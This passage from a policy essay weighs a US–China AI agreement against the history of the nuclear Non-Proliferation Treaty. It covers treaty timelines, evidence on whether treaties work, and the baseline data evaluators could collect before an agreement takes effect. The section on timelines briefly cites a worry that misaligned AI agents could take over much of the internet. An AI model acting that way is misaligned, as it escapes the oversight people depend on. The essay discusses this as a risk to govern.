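### Whether Washington and Beijing would sponsor a deal

In Coe and Vaynman's earlier model of the NPT, the United States and the Soviet Union each restrained its own friends because each gained if the other did the same. Washington and Beijing share a similar interest in stopping other states and terrorists from getting AI that could help create a pandemic or shut down a power grid. An agreement limited to that purpose would look much like the NPT.

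In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the White House expected a new dialogue on AI to meet by November. These steps help the two sides talk in a crisis but do not commit either to restraint. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi Jinping said that AI must develop under human control.

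The United States and China would find it much harder to agree to restrain each other. Amodei's September essay combined a call for a slowdown with a request not to sell China powerful chips, and China's commerce ministry rejected it. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that China will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should threaten to restrict trade unless China accepts mutual limits.

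The nuclear record gives mixed support to that advice. Suppliers' threats pushed Italy and Japan to ratify the NPT, but both were American allies that depended on foreign fuel, and neither was seriously trying to build a bomb. China is a rival with its own AI industry, and it stayed out of the NPT until 1992 even though the treaty recognised its arsenal as permanent. Such pressure would probably work better on smaller countries that buy American or Chinese chips, where it would again limit spread.

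### How long a treaty takes

The NPT opened for signature seven years after the UN General Assembly had called for such an agreement. After signing it, West Germany took more than five years to ratify it, and Japan more than six. Amodei worried in September that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents could take over much of the internet. Even if his estimate is several years too early, an agreement that moved at the NPT's pace could take effect after the systems it was meant to prevent had been built.

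Nuclear diplomacy was sometimes much quicker. Canada suspended nuclear cooperation with India within days of India's test in May 1974. Suppliers could act fast because their decisions did not require ratification. A few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips, so the governments that regulate those companies could act just as quickly, at least while buyers have no good alternative.

Voluntary promises are also quick to make. According to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026), technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord in September. But promises that companies can sign quickly tend to require little of them, so their record of compliance could look very good, like that of the school orchestra in Downs and his co-authors' example.

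Advocates disagree about whether domestic or international rules should come first. Britain is seeking an international agreement before it writes a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests it may be better to start with American regulation, although the same group's long-term plan put international coordination first. Starting at home is faster and lets governments find out which rules work. It also makes a later treaty's effect harder to measure, because a country that already regulates its companies will comply with a treaty requiring the same rules even if the treaty changes nothing.

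### How other treaties have done

The NPT is one of more than 250,000 international treaties. Steven Hoffman and colleagues spent ten years collecting quantitative studies of whether treaties work, and published the results in 2022. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 evaluations. They then combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies.

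*Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved them. In other fields, such as the environment and human rights, enforcement was the only design feature that showed potential to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman therefore recommend that negotiators include enforcement mechanisms.

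This is discouraging for AI agreements, but the studies have the same weakness as those of the NPT. They compare members with non-members, so they miss any effect a treaty has on both. The states that accept enforcement may also be the ones that already intended to comply. If so, adding penalties to an AI treaty would drive away reluctant states without changing how the others behave.

Still, the finding fits the nuclear evidence fairly well. Inspections deter cheating only if somebody is willing to punish it, and the NPT's best-documented successes in getting reluctant states to join came when suppliers could withhold fuel. An AI agreement could copy this by making access to chips depend on inspections. It would then resemble a trade treaty, in which the members themselves can withhold something valuable from a member that breaks the rules.

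### What to record before an agreement starts

Historians of the NPT are still arguing about when Sweden's programme ended and whether Argentina and Brazil were trying to build a bomb. Much of that uncertainty arose because nobody recorded governments' intentions before they joined. Evaluators of an AI agreement could avoid some of these problems by collecting five kinds of evidence in advance:

- *Existing behaviour.* They should record how each developer tests its models, what computing it uses and which incidents it reports, starting before negotiations begin, because companies may change their behaviour in anticipation.
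- *Plans.* Developers could deposit confidential plans for the next two years with an independent body. A company that later slows down can then show whether it had meant to anyway.
- *Reasons for joining.* Evaluators need to know whether a signer volunteered or joined under pressure, and what it received in return, as Italy's diplomatic records eventually revealed.
- *Definitions.* They should settle in advance what counts as a serious incident, a training run or an independent evaluation, so that nobody can choose the definition that gives the preferred result.
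- *The same facts about non-signers.* Without these there is no comparison group, and companies that stay out have little reason to provide them unless a government requires it.

With this evidence, researchers could compare changes rather than levels. Suppose that before an agreement outside experts evaluate 70 per cent of signers' new models and 20 per cent of non-signers', and that afterwards the figures are 90 and 35 per cent. The later gap is 55 percentage points, but most of it was there already. The estimated effect is:

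(90 − 70) − (35 − 20) = 5 points

Even this calculation could understate the agreement's effect. Amodei argues that one company's good practice pushes its competitors to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top". If non-signers improved because signers did, the agreement caused some of the 15-point improvement that the calculation subtracts. Asking forecasters beforehand what both groups would do with and without the agreement would give a rough check.

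Governments could also use a lottery to study the effect of embedded evaluators. If ten companies agree to admit evaluators but there are only enough for five, the lottery could decide which companies get them first. Suppose that five of the ten then disclose a serious problem within a year. If evaluators had no effect, there would be about a 10 per cent chance that at least four of those five companies had them, and a 1 in 252 chance that all five did. With so few companies, only a large effect would show up clearly, and the lottery would measure the effect of evaluators on companies that had already agreed to have them, not the effect of the agreement itself.

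The AI Security Institute could publish the definitions with the standards it is preparing for the G20, and start collecting the figures before governments negotiate the Manchester Compact. Once developers know what the compact is likely to require, some will begin to adjust, and it will be too late to record what they would have done without it.
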